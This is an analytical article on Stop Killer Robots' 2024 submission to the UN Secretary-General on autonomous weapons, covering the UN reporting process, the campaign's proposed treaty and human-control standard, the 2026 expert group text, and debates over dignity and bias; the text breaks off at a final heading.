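# Stop Killer Robots' 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons

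## The UN's request for views and what became of the replies

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly ordered a request for views on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, replied to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, with a statement of about three pages titled *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The UN's copy is dated 20 May 2024. The campaign defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once a person activates it, detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor data, without anyone directly approving the particular strike.

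The campaign called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so that a person could always foresee and judge the effects of an attack and answer for them. It wanted the prohibitions to cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, even one under close human control. It also wanted states to negotiate the treaty through the General Assembly, where no single state could block it.

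Human Rights Watch and six other organisations founded Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. By May 2024 the campaign had, by its own count, more than 250 member organisations and academic partners working across 70 countries. Until then it had worked mainly in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's parties decide by consensus, and a Group of Governmental Experts set up under it conducts the talks. In New York, the General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament and votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does.

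### Resolution 78/241

The General Assembly had never adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons before 2023, according to *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the campaign's own research team, Automated Decision Research. Austria introduced the draft resolution in the First Committee. Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024) lists 43 sponsors, including Austria. The committee held 11 separate recorded votes on provisions of the text before approving the whole, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), so some states evidently objected to particular passages. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), on 22 December 2023, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining.

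The resolution is two pages long and cautious. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. It voiced concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups. It stressed the urgent need to address these problems, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva. The Assembly ordered a report and put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of its next session, but did not call for a treaty or negotiations.

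The Assembly's instructions for that report treated states differently from everyone else. In paragraph 2, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states, write a substantive report reflecting "the full range of views received", and reprint the replies in an annex. In paragraph 3, it asked him to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, the scientific community and industry. It asked only that he include these views in the annex, in their original language.

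The UN's officials read "the full range of views received" as covering only the views of states, though the phrase could also cover those of other contributors. The wording supports the officials' reading, since paragraph 2 deals only with states and paragraph 3 assigns everyone else's views to the annex. The preamble recognises the "valuable contributions" of civil society organisations to the debate, but this did not entitle them to have their arguments summarised.

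### From invitation to report

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent its note to states on 1 February 2024. It also wrote to civil society groups. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) responds to one such letter, dated 7 February. The PEAC Institute answered on 8 February, but most organisations waited until late April or May. The campaign's reply arrived on 20 May. The office reprinted the views it had received by 25 May and promised to post later ones on its website.

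The Secretary-General's report is dated 1 July 2024. Guterres released an advance copy to the public on 6 August, with the final version due later that month, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report* (2024).

The Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has the document number A/79/88 and runs to 179 pages, but the report proper takes up only pages 5 to 19. After a short introduction, sections II to VI summarise states' replies on definitions, concerns and possible benefits, the talks so far and next steps. Officials wrote these 84 paragraphs without naming the states behind each view, using phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", so readers have to look in annex I to find out which government held a position. Section VII gives the Secretary-General's own observations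 and conclusions in six paragraphs.

Annex II contains the submissions from the ICRC and civil society, including the campaign's full text on pages 167 to 170. The main body of the report does not quote or summarise that text, or attribute any view to the campaign. The UN translated the replies of states but not the texts in this annex, so in the English edition a joint reply by Paraguayan organisations is in Spanish and one by the French organisation Protection is in Arabic.

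A non-state organization's view could still appear in the body of the report if a state had adopted it. Paragraph 8, for example, includes the ICRC's working definition of an autonomous weapons system because some states had drawn on it in their replies. The campaign's ideas could have entered the report the same way, but the summary would not show this, since officials recorded what states wrote and seldom recorded where the ideas came from.

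Apart from the account of the request itself, the body mentions civil society twice. In paragraph 62, the officials noted that several states had stressed the importance of contributions by "all stakeholders", which included international organisations, civil society, academia and industry. Several states wanted closer cooperation with these groups "as appropriate", and at least one thought that treaty negotiations should take place in the forum most open to these groups. This is close to the campaign's own position, but the paragraph attributes it to a state. In paragraph 88, Guterres called the numerous replies evidence of the "strong interest" of states, international organisations and civil society in the subject, but he did not discuss what civil society had written.

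This division matters to anyone who cites A/79/88, because a sentence in it may summarise the views of unnamed governments, state Guterres's own conclusion, or come from an advocacy group's text that the UN reprinted. Press coverage has blurred the difference. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, wrote that the report "summarizes" the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, but it contains no summary of the civil society views.

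### How many replies there were

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), a news release, reported 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. The annexes contain fewer entries in both categories.

| Respondents | Entries in the annexes of A/79/88 | Count published in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| States, groups of states and regional organisations | 46 | 58 |
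| ICRC, civil society and others | 29 | 33 |
| Total | 75 | 91 |

Annex I contains 46 entries, 45 from states or groups of states and one from the European Union. Annex II contains 29, one from the International Committee of the Red Cross and 28 under the heading "Civil society".

Stop Killer Robots explains most of the gap in a footnote. The campaign took its total of 91 from the disarmament office's online library, which also holds the replies that arrived after 25 May and that the report leaves out. Automated Decision Research classed 58 of the 91 as coming from states, groups of states or international organisations, and the figure of 33 is the remainder. Brazil, Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Caribbean Community appear in the research team's overview but have no entry of their own in annex I. The overview also mentions a submission by the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions,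 an independent expert, which is one of the four non-state replies missing from annex II. The other three were probably late as well.

The correct figure for what the UN printed is 29. Joint replies do not explain the difference. Seven of the 28 civil-society entries have more than one signatory, but counting every organisation named in them gives more than 45.

### Who else replied

The Assembly had invited views from industry and the scientific community, but annex II has no heading for either, and none of its entries comes from an arms manufacturer or a large technology company. Scientists are represented only through bodies such as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts on robotics, law and ethics that wants a treaty. Almost all of the 28 civil-society replies included a call for new binding rules of some kind.

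Many of the replies came from members of the campaign, and their demands overlap heavily with its own. Norwegian People's Aid and Mines Action Canada aligned themselves with the campaign's submission and added an argument from their work on landmines. Article 36, PAX, SafeGround and a group of Finnish peace organisations each asked for the same two prohibitions as the campaign and for duties to keep the remaining weapons under human control. Protection's Arabic text follows the campaign's wording closely, including its list of what the user of a weapon must understand. The Finnish groups and a Pakistani member, the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization, used the same sentence to describe the campaign. In its full submission, Human Rights Watch endorsed the campaign's call "as a member". The shorter version in the annex omits that endorsement, but it includes the call for the same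 two prohibitions and mentions that Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign.

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many separate judgements the Secretary-General received, but it shows that the campaign could get its members to send the UN the same core demands in the same few weeks.

The campaign's members did not agree on everything. Peace Movement Aotearoa, a founding member from New Zealand, wanted the treaty to cover software that generates targets for people to approve, but the campaign's submission treats such decision-support systems as a related danger, not as autonomous weapons. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wanted a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons outright. Acheson (2024), summarizing that reply in *WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also called for dismantling "the structures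 of state violence as a whole". The campaign's proposal is more moderate and would leave some autonomous weapons lawful under conditions.

Other organisations had different priorities. The Arms Control Association wrote mainly about nuclear war, and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War concentrated on nuclear command. The Association feared that autonomous weapons might find and threaten an enemy's hidden missiles or submarines, pushing that enemy to put its nuclear forces on alert in a crisis. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy disagreed with the campaign about the forum. It thought the expert group in Geneva was the most realistic route to a treaty and advised against a parallel process while the group was still at work. The PEAC Institute rejected the premise of the exercise. It called whatever the UN decided about these weapons "irrelevant" because, it argued,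 the problem lay in the thinking behind them.

### Agreement is not influence

In his conclusions Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others, and he condemned the targeting of humans by machines. The campaign had asked for much the same in May, but the dates make it unlikely that its submission persuaded him.

Guterres had already called for such a treaty in his 2023 New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper on international security. On 5 October 2023 he repeated the call jointly with the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric. They asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026 and described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross". In paragraph 90 of the United Nations report, Guterres called it "a moral line that must not be crossed" and wrote that he was reiterating his call. The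 borrowing that can be documented is the campaign's from Guterres, since its submission cited the joint call and declared strong support for it.

In its overview of the replies, Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research team, correctly predicted that the Secretary-General would repeat his call for a treaty by 2026 and stress the need for human control. It based the prediction on his consistent earlier statements.

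The agreement may also have come from states. By the research team's count, 35 of the 58 replies from states and intergovernmental bodies clearly supported negotiating a treaty, and 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Guterres could have drawn his conclusions from these replies without using annex II.

The campaign may have influenced Guterres before its 2024 submission. It had been lobbying for more than a decade by then, and Human Rights Watch cites a submission the campaign made in July 2023 for the New Agenda for Peace. That earlier submission shows that the campaign was in contact with the UN about autonomous weapons, but not that it changed Guterres's mind. Crediting the 2024 submission with an effect would require evidence that his position moved towards the campaign's on some point after May 2024. His call for a treaty is not such evidence, because he restated it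 in terms that match the earlier call that states had cited in their replies.

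## The proposed treaty: scope, human control and two tiers of rules

The campaign's proposed treaty would cover many more weapons than it would prohibit. The campaign defined autonomous weapons broadly, then used a standard of human control to decide which ones states should ban and which they should regulate.

### The definition

Stop Killer Robots defined autonomous weapons as weapons that respond to data from sensors, such as a camera or a radar receiver, and can strike without direct approval for some time after a person activates them. During that time, the sensor processing determines which object the weapon hits, and exactly when and where. The user may know what kind of object the weapon will attack, but not which one.

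This last element separates autonomous weapons from ordinary guided ones. When a crew fires a missile at a building they have chosen, the sensors only help the missile reach it. The definition also excludes a drone whose pilot approves each shot, but it would include the drone if the pilot could leave it to find and strike targets on its own, even for a few minutes.

The definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence or to be lethal. A simple sensor with a fixed trigger could meet it, because the campaign was concerned with the automated process, not how sophisticated the software was. States disagreed on both points. Some thought AI could be a defining characteristic and others thought it unnecessary, according to paragraph 9 of the United Nations report. Israel wanted the talks to stay on "lethal" systems, and China warned that dropping the word would complicate and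 delay them. Austria saw no justification for the word, since humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, as Automated Decision Research noted in its overview.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign wanted meaningful human control over every autonomous weapon that the treaty left lawful. Under this standard, a person must be able to make a moral and legal judgement about the effects of an attack and fulfil the duty to apply the law. A human user must also bear moral and legal responsibility for those effects. The user therefore has to be able to anticipate the effects well enough beforehand, and to understand and explain them afterwards. The campaign listed four requirements:

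- The user has a sufficient functional understanding of how the system works.
- The system is predictable and reliable.
- The user sufficiently understands the place where the weapon will operate and how it will function there.
- The user can limit the weapon's operation in time and space.

Functional understanding presumably means knowing what the weapon will react to and what might fool it, rather than being able to read its code. Knowledge of the place also matters, because a weapon that reliably recognises tanks on a test range may still surprise a user who does not know there are tractors nearby. The longer a weapon searches and the further it travels, the more the situation can change, so limits in time and space stop the user's judgement from going out of date.

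The campaign introduced its list with the words "among other requirements", so the list was not meant to be complete. Paragraph 13 of the report contains a longer list, which UN officials drew from states' replies. It includes the ability to limit the types of targets and the scale of use, to change the system's objective, and to interrupt or deactivate the system. The campaign did not ask for a way to stop a weapon after launch, although for a weapon that flies for hours this could matter as much as understanding how it works.

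### Three weapons under the rule

The treaty would prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people, because the campaign considers such targeting an affront to human dignity. It would also prohibit weapons that target only objects if their users could not meet the requirements, and regulate the others.

The campaign said a weapon's "technical configuration or environment of use" could cause control to fail. The same weapon might therefore be lawful at sea and prohibited in a city. The campaign did not distinguish between banning a weapon and banning a way of using it, but a government would need to know whether it had to destroy its stock of the weapon or only avoid using it in cities.

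A warship's automatic missile defence falls within the definition when the crew allow it to fire by itself. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains why people can control such systems fairly easily. The user is present, can see how the surroundings change, and can adjust the system or switch it off. The system's targets are munitions in the sky, which have a simple, fixed profile, so the user is likely to understand what might trigger it. The treaty would regulate this system.

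The result is less certain if the system can also fire on crewed aircraft, because the campaign did not say whether a weapon "targets people" when it aims at a vehicle with people inside. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a more precise test, which would prohibit a weapon if a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers it, or if its target profile represents a person. That test would probably not prohibit a system that looks for the shape or speed of an aircraft.

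A radar-homing loitering munition circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives on the source. Its trigger is simple and its target is an object. Control depends mainly on what else is transmitting in the area, who is near the radar and how long the munition can search. An operator who sent it over a known air-defence site for twenty minutes could probably meet the treaty's requirements, but one who sent it over an unfamiliar region for several hours probably could not, and the treaty would prohibit that use. The campaign set no limit in hours or kilometres and did not explain how much knowledge is "sufficient".

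It also did not restrict the kinds of object that a weapon may attack. The ICRC wants to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can lose their military role before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The radar-homing munition would satisfy this restriction only if it could distinguish military radars from civilian ones.

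A system that keeps learning after deployment is harder to classify. The user's training and the developer's tests are based on the weapon as it was at the time, so they become less reliable as the software changes. If learning can alter what the weapon treats as a target, the user cannot sufficiently anticipate its effects, and the treaty would prohibit the weapon. A system that learned only to navigate better might be allowed. The campaign did not mention learning systems, so it is unclear whether developers would have to freeze the software, retest it after every update, or show that the changes stay within set bounds. The United Kingdom, which sees no need for new law, was more specific, telling the UN that safeguards over a weapon's life cycle must cover any changes made after it enters service.

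### What the campaign left out

The campaign proposed no way to verify compliance. Verification would be difficult because a drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. The campaign also proposed no rules on transfers to other states or armed groups, and no procedures for dealing with violations.

Negotiators would normally settle such matters, and a three-page statement could not cover them all, but some states had raised them. Their suggestions, in paragraphs 82 and 83 of the UN report, included a register of weapons, regular reporting, a monitoring process, investigations with redress for violations, and measures against proliferation. Moldova asked for international as well as national mechanisms for monitoring and legal accountability. Without some such measures, each government would decide for itself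 whether its weapons met the campaign's requirements.

### Objections from states with advanced weapons

Several states wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences from the definition, arguing that these systems are defensive, follow fixed rules instead of probabilities, and have been in service for decades without legal controversy. The United States, in its reply in annex I of the United Nations report, cited the Aegis and Patriot systems, and homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch, as evidence that the law allows a weapon to select and engage targets. Russia opposed placing existing highly automated systems in a special category. It would define lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous, uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition" that need no operator involvement, which might exclude loitering munitions.

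These are reasons not to ban missile defences, but the campaign's treaty would leave most of them lawful. It would require users to understand and limit them, as competent crews presumably do already. A weapon can be defensive without its user being able to foresee what it will hit. But fixed rules make a system easier to predict, and a state could use this to show that its system meets the requirements.

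States also disagreed about the standard of control. The United States does not use the term "meaningful human control" in its policies. It argued that focusing on control would obscure the real task of making sure machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It thought no single level of human judgement fits every context, and expected automatic functions to become preferable to manual control in more situations as engineers improve them. Russia thought "meaningful human control" had no legal bearing and politicised the discussion. Israel pointed out that no rule of international law requires human control over weapons. The United Kingdom used the phrase, but wanted the type and timing of human involvement to vary with the weapon and its setting. India accepted the expert group's 2023 conclusion that "control" is needed to comply with the law, and gave priority to agreeing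 on definitions.

This objection would be strong against a rule that a person must approve every strike, but the campaign did not propose one. Its requirements concern what users know and what they can limit, and "sufficient" knowledge can differ between a ship at sea and a drone over a town. Russia's own list of ways to exercise control overlaps with the campaign's, since it includes reliability, limits on time and area, and prompt deactivation. The main difference is that Russia wanted each state to decide which forms of control to use. However, the campaign's wording is so flexible that a government could call almost any arrangement sufficient.

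The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom also held that existing humanitarian law was enough. It already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and it forbids weapons that cannot be used within those rules. India did not go quite so far, but it warned against stigmatising the technology and argued, like the other four, that autonomy could improve compliance with the law. The campaign's treaty would allow more accurate weapons as long as they attacked objects rather than people and their users could control them.

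The United States and six allies had also proposed draft articles with two tiers, both based on existing law. The campaign's treaty would add new prohibitions, so support for a "two-tier approach" is a poor measure of support for that treaty.

The campaign answered briefly that states and experts had "decisively demonstrated" the need for specific rules, but did not set out their arguments. Its opponents made points that support this case better. Israel argued that predictability, foreseeability and human control are not rules of humanitarian law. If so, a treaty that required them would add to the law. Russia observed that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons but does not specify how or require them to publish the results. It concluded that a common review procedure would be futile. One could equally conclude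 that states need one, although the campaign did not propose it.

Existing law prohibits indiscriminate autonomous weapons, so the campaign cannot claim that autonomous weapons are unregulated. But states have not agreed on how much a user must know before activating one, and on that point the campaign has the better case.

### Where the Secretary-General drew the line

Guterres also wanted two tiers, but his prohibition was narrower. In paragraph 90 of the United Nations report, he called for a ban on systems that function "without human control or oversight" and that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The "and" leaves it unclear whether a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned. The campaign would prohibit a weapon if its operator watches a screen but does not understand what the weapon will attack. Guterres might only regulate it, because someone is overseeing it.

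The Secretary-General was more categorical about weapons that kill people, writing in paragraph 89 that international law should ban machines with the "power and discretion" to take human lives. This is close to the campaign's other prohibition, but the campaign would also ban non-lethal targeting of people.

Many states supported two tiers of rules, and many wanted to prohibit systems that operate completely outside human control. Some proposed banning weapons whose effects users cannot reliably predict, understand or explain, which is close to the campaign's test. Only "several" called for a ban on systems designed to target humans directly. Automated Decision Research found that 36 of 58 replies favoured a standard of human control and 12 referred to the need for a ban on targeting people.

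### The expert group's text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report with a set of elements for a possible instrument. The report is not a treaty, but Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreement of 128 countries as a first step towards treaty talks.

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Neither this definition nor the campaign's requires artificial intelligence, but this one covers only systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". An earlier draft by the group's chair, quoted in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by AWS*, did not include this condition. On a narrow reading, the condition excludes weapons that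 only injure people or destroy unoccupied equipment. A ship's missile defence might then be excluded unless it could also shoot down crewed aircraft, while the radar-homing munition would be covered if it could kill the radar's crew.

In another respect the definition is wider than the group's earlier drafts, which covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Under those drafts, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Aurel Sari argued in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover sensors and computers merely because they can contribute to an attack. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

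The group also removed many safeguards at its last session. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) compared the final text with the chair's June draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The table lists the deletions it found alongside the campaign's 2024 demands.

| Provision deleted from the June draft | Closest demand in the campaign's submission |
|---|---|
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a system operates | Systems should be predictable and reliable, and users able to explain an attack's effects |
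| No use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires | Ban on systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control |
| Limit on the number of attacks a system may carry out autonomously | Limits in time and space |
| No substantial change to targets or mission parameters without human action or approval | None |
| Legal review of modifications that affect targeting | None |
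| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law | A ban, but no list of forbidden activities |

In August the ICRC had urged states to keep the first two provisions. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear, and a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Turkey called absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems. Pakistan replied that it sought predictable systems, not absolute predictability.

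Israel objected to the second provision, arguing that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available, and does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States called the provision redundant, because another clause already limited use to what international law allows. These objections are hard to reconcile, since Israel thought the provision went beyond existing law and the United States thought it repeated that law. Austria replied that the provision had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing obligations. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December, recorded agreement only on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was, so any state could still reopen the provision.

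*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that US and Russian diplomats led the rewriting during the last 15 hours of the talks. The changes also removed provisions on ethical considerations and on human review before attacks on AI-selected targets. The Post noted that the Pentagon's 2023 guidelines contain similar clauses. The United States may therefore have objected more to an international commitment than to the safeguards themselves.

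States also disagreed over whether to require "human judgement and control", as the June draft did, or "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision, for instance by stopping an attack. Portugal and Pakistan feared that the reversed wording would allow control without human involvement. 한겨레21 reported that the United States and others had removed "human control", which suggests that the reversed wording prevailed. If so, the text still requires human judgement but no longer explicitly requires human control, the campaign's central demand. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the result a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

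The draft that states brought to the September session did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC thought this omission significantly undermined the text and proposed wording to add a ban. Accounts of the session describe states deleting safeguards but not adding prohibitions, so the adopted text almost certainly lacks the ban too.

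## Digital dehumanisation and the ban on weapons that target people

The campaign called autonomous weapons that target people an extreme example of "digital dehumanisation". Its 2024 submission used the term twice without defining it. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), which answered a separate UN request for views on military uses of artificial intelligence, defines it as the process of reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions that harm their lives. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) describes the idea as a central theme of the campaign's conference in Costa Rica in February 2023.

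The definition would cover a bank that refuses someone a loan because of a credit score, as well as a gun that shoots someone because of their body heat, since it requires neither a weapon nor a machine that acts alone. Few people would ban every practice that fits it, so the campaign needed further reasons for banning these weapons. It gave two, one about dignity and one about bias.

### Why human control would not be enough

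Stop Killer Robots wanted the ban on weapons that target people to apply "even if used with meaningful human control".

Suppose soldiers guard an ammunition depot with a gun that fires at anyone who climbs the fence. They know what sets it off, have tested it thoroughly, and switch it on only at night, when nobody has a reason to be there. They could probably meet all the campaign's requirements for control, but the treaty would still prohibit the gun. The prohibition would apply even if the gun only ever hit enemy soldiers, because the campaign objected to digital dehumanisation "for civilian and military victims alike".

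In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer point out that it is risky to oppose these weapons by arguing that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, because the weapons become acceptable once people believe that machines can. They advise opponents to put human dignity first. The case for the campaign's ban on weapons that target people would survive any improvement in accuracy, but only if the dignity argument is sound.

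### The dignity argument

The campaign stated this argument in one sentence. Its premises are roughly these:

- An autonomous weapon that targets people selects them by matching sensor data to a profile.
- Selecting people for attack in this way reduces them to objects.
- Reducing people to objects violates their dignity.
- Human control over the weapon does not change how it selects them.

If all four premises are true, and states should not accept such a violation, then states should prohibit the weapons no matter how well people control them. The premise about how the weapons work is hard to dispute because it follows from the campaign's definition, but the other premises are more doubtful.

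A missile or an artillery shell also seems to treat people as objects. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, takes this objection seriously in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must address them as a subject. Using an autonomous weapon appears to break this rule, because nobody decides whether the particular person it finds should live or die. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away is unlikely to know who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If commanders can respect the people they kill with these weapons, they can presumably do so with a robot, which is also a tool. One could even argue that a sensor that checks whether someone is carrying a rifle takes more account of that person than a shell does.

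Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, defend the distinction against the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Heller had compared autonomous weapons to "reconnaissance by fire", a practice in which soldiers choose targets by location without knowing whom they will hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier, unlike a machine, still understands what it means to kill a person. This is true, but the commander who launches the machine understands it too. The better reply is that the soldier judges the situation when firing, while the commander has to judge it before the weapon has found anyone. This distinguishes autonomous weapons from rifles and shells, and to a lesser extent from mines.

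Sparrow's own solution is to treat respect as partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and concludes that making people liable to be killed by robots treats them "like vermin". This version of the argument suits the campaign best, since the insult would remain even if a commander had full control. But it depends on public attitudes, which could change, particularly if robots turned out to kill fewer bystanders. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

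Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews the literature and finds no agreement on what "dignity" means. Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic she discusses, defines it as a set of basic individual rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated or treated merely as a means. He thinks autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of civilians, for example by causing them intense dread, but not that of soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. He adds that remotely controlled missiles can cause the same dread. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but that they are not unique in this and that dignity is not the most compelling reason to ban them. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. The campaign's submission did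 little more than assert it, though its three pages left little room for argument.

Birnbacher's point about soldiers leads to another objection, that the law already allows combatants to kill each other, often in horrible ways. But the law has never allowed them to use any means they choose. States have banned exploding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect, even against lawful targets. Most of these bans are meant to prevent unnecessary suffering, however, and a missile causes the same injuries whether a pilot or a computer selects the target. Sparrow's example of the corpse is a closer precedent, because there the law forbids an act for what it expresses.

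The premise about human control is the hardest to defend. If a user's moral and legal judgement is good enough when the attack destroys a tank and its crew, it is unclear why it would not be good enough when the same soldiers are on foot. The campaign has to hold that the method of selecting targets is wrong in itself, whatever the user knows and intends. That view is coherent and many people share it, but the submission did not argue for it.

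### Would the ban cost civilian lives?

If machines turned out to be more careful than soldiers, a categorical ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, considers it wrong to reject autonomous weapons that would kill fewer civilians. He would allow one only where it complies with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers would in the same situation, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove this. He argues that fear, fatigue, anger and prejudice distort soldiers' judgement, and that no exercise can realistically prepare them for the fear of death. Machines, he argues, do not feel that fear and can train on many more situations. He writes that he will happily join the campaign if machines never reach the human standard.

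Schwarz and Renic call the expectation that machines will morally outperform people "an article of faith". They trace two of the accuracy figures that Heller used, both about 95%, to material from the companies selling the products. One came from a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. A battlefield has smoke, camouflage and enemies who try to deceive the sensors, so these figures are weak evidence of how a weapon would perform there.

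Sparrow disputes the standard of comparison, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that others usually kill three. This is right about the soldier but less convincing as advice to a government. A government that followed it would have to explain to the third victim's family why it chose the method that kills more civilians.

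Others doubt that removing emotion makes killing more humane. Renic and Schwarz (2023) dispute this in *Crimes of Dispassion*, drawing on the history of systematic killing. According to Utrecht University's summary, their comparisons include the Nazis' classification of human beings, and they warn that routine, computerised targeting weakens the sense of responsibility of those who carry it out. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022) adds that atrocities usually come from systems rather than individual personalities, and that autonomous weapons would extend the reach of people who want to commit them. These are good reasons not to assume that weapons without emotions would be more humane, but they do not show that a lawful army would kill more civilians with them.

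The disagreement has limited bearing on the campaign's proposal, because the ban on targeting people would apply mainly on land, where even Heller is least confident that machines will outperform people. Heller thinks they may soon do so in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. Air and sea targets are mostly aircraft, missiles and ships, which the ban probably wouldn't cover. Few civilian lives would therefore probably be lost because of the ban at present, though the number could grow.

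### The bias argument

The campaign's other argument concerns who would die by mistake:

- The data that developers use to train algorithms carry society's prejudices, and the algorithms reproduce them.
- The harm falls disproportionately on racialised and historically marginalised people, as it already does with other automated decisions.
- An autonomous weapon that targets people could turn such a bias into a death.
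- Decisions about life and death must not rest on biased technology.

The claim about training data is well founded for software that learns from examples, but not every autonomous weapon uses such software. A gun that fires at any warm, moving object has no training data, so although it might kill indiscriminately, it would not have learned society's prejudices. The ban would cover such a gun, but the argument about training data does not apply to it.

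Neither submission cited a study to show who suffers from automated errors. The 2025 text referred generally to documented harm from facial recognition and other surveillance tools. In war, the people most at risk would probably be those poorly represented in the training data, and a developer may have few usable recordings of people in the area where the weapon will operate. Schwarz and Renic report that research on recognising violent behaviour already suffers from a shortage of data, and that the same action can look different from one person to the next, while different actions can look alike.

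In 2024 the campaign wrote of a "risk" that biased technologies would decide who lives, but by 2025 it stated that AI systems "inevitably" reproduce the biases of society and that nobody can eliminate them. Heller notes that scientists have successfully debiased AI in several non-military settings, while human prejudice is very hard to correct, above all in combat. Heller and the campaign may both be right, since a developer can reduce a bias without removing it. But if some bias always remains, in soldiers as well as in machines, bias alone cannot rule out the machine. The campaign would need to show that the machine's bias is worse, or that it is worse to die from a machine's prejudice than from a person's, which would require it to rely on dignity.

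On its own, the bias argument supports strict testing and a ban on systems that fail, but not a ban on all weapons that target people. Article 36, a member organisation of the campaign, makes a more careful argument in its *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), which presents bias as one of several reasons for the same ban and limits the concern to "certain AI processes".

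### What counts as targeting people

The campaign did not define "targeting people", and the boundary is not obvious.

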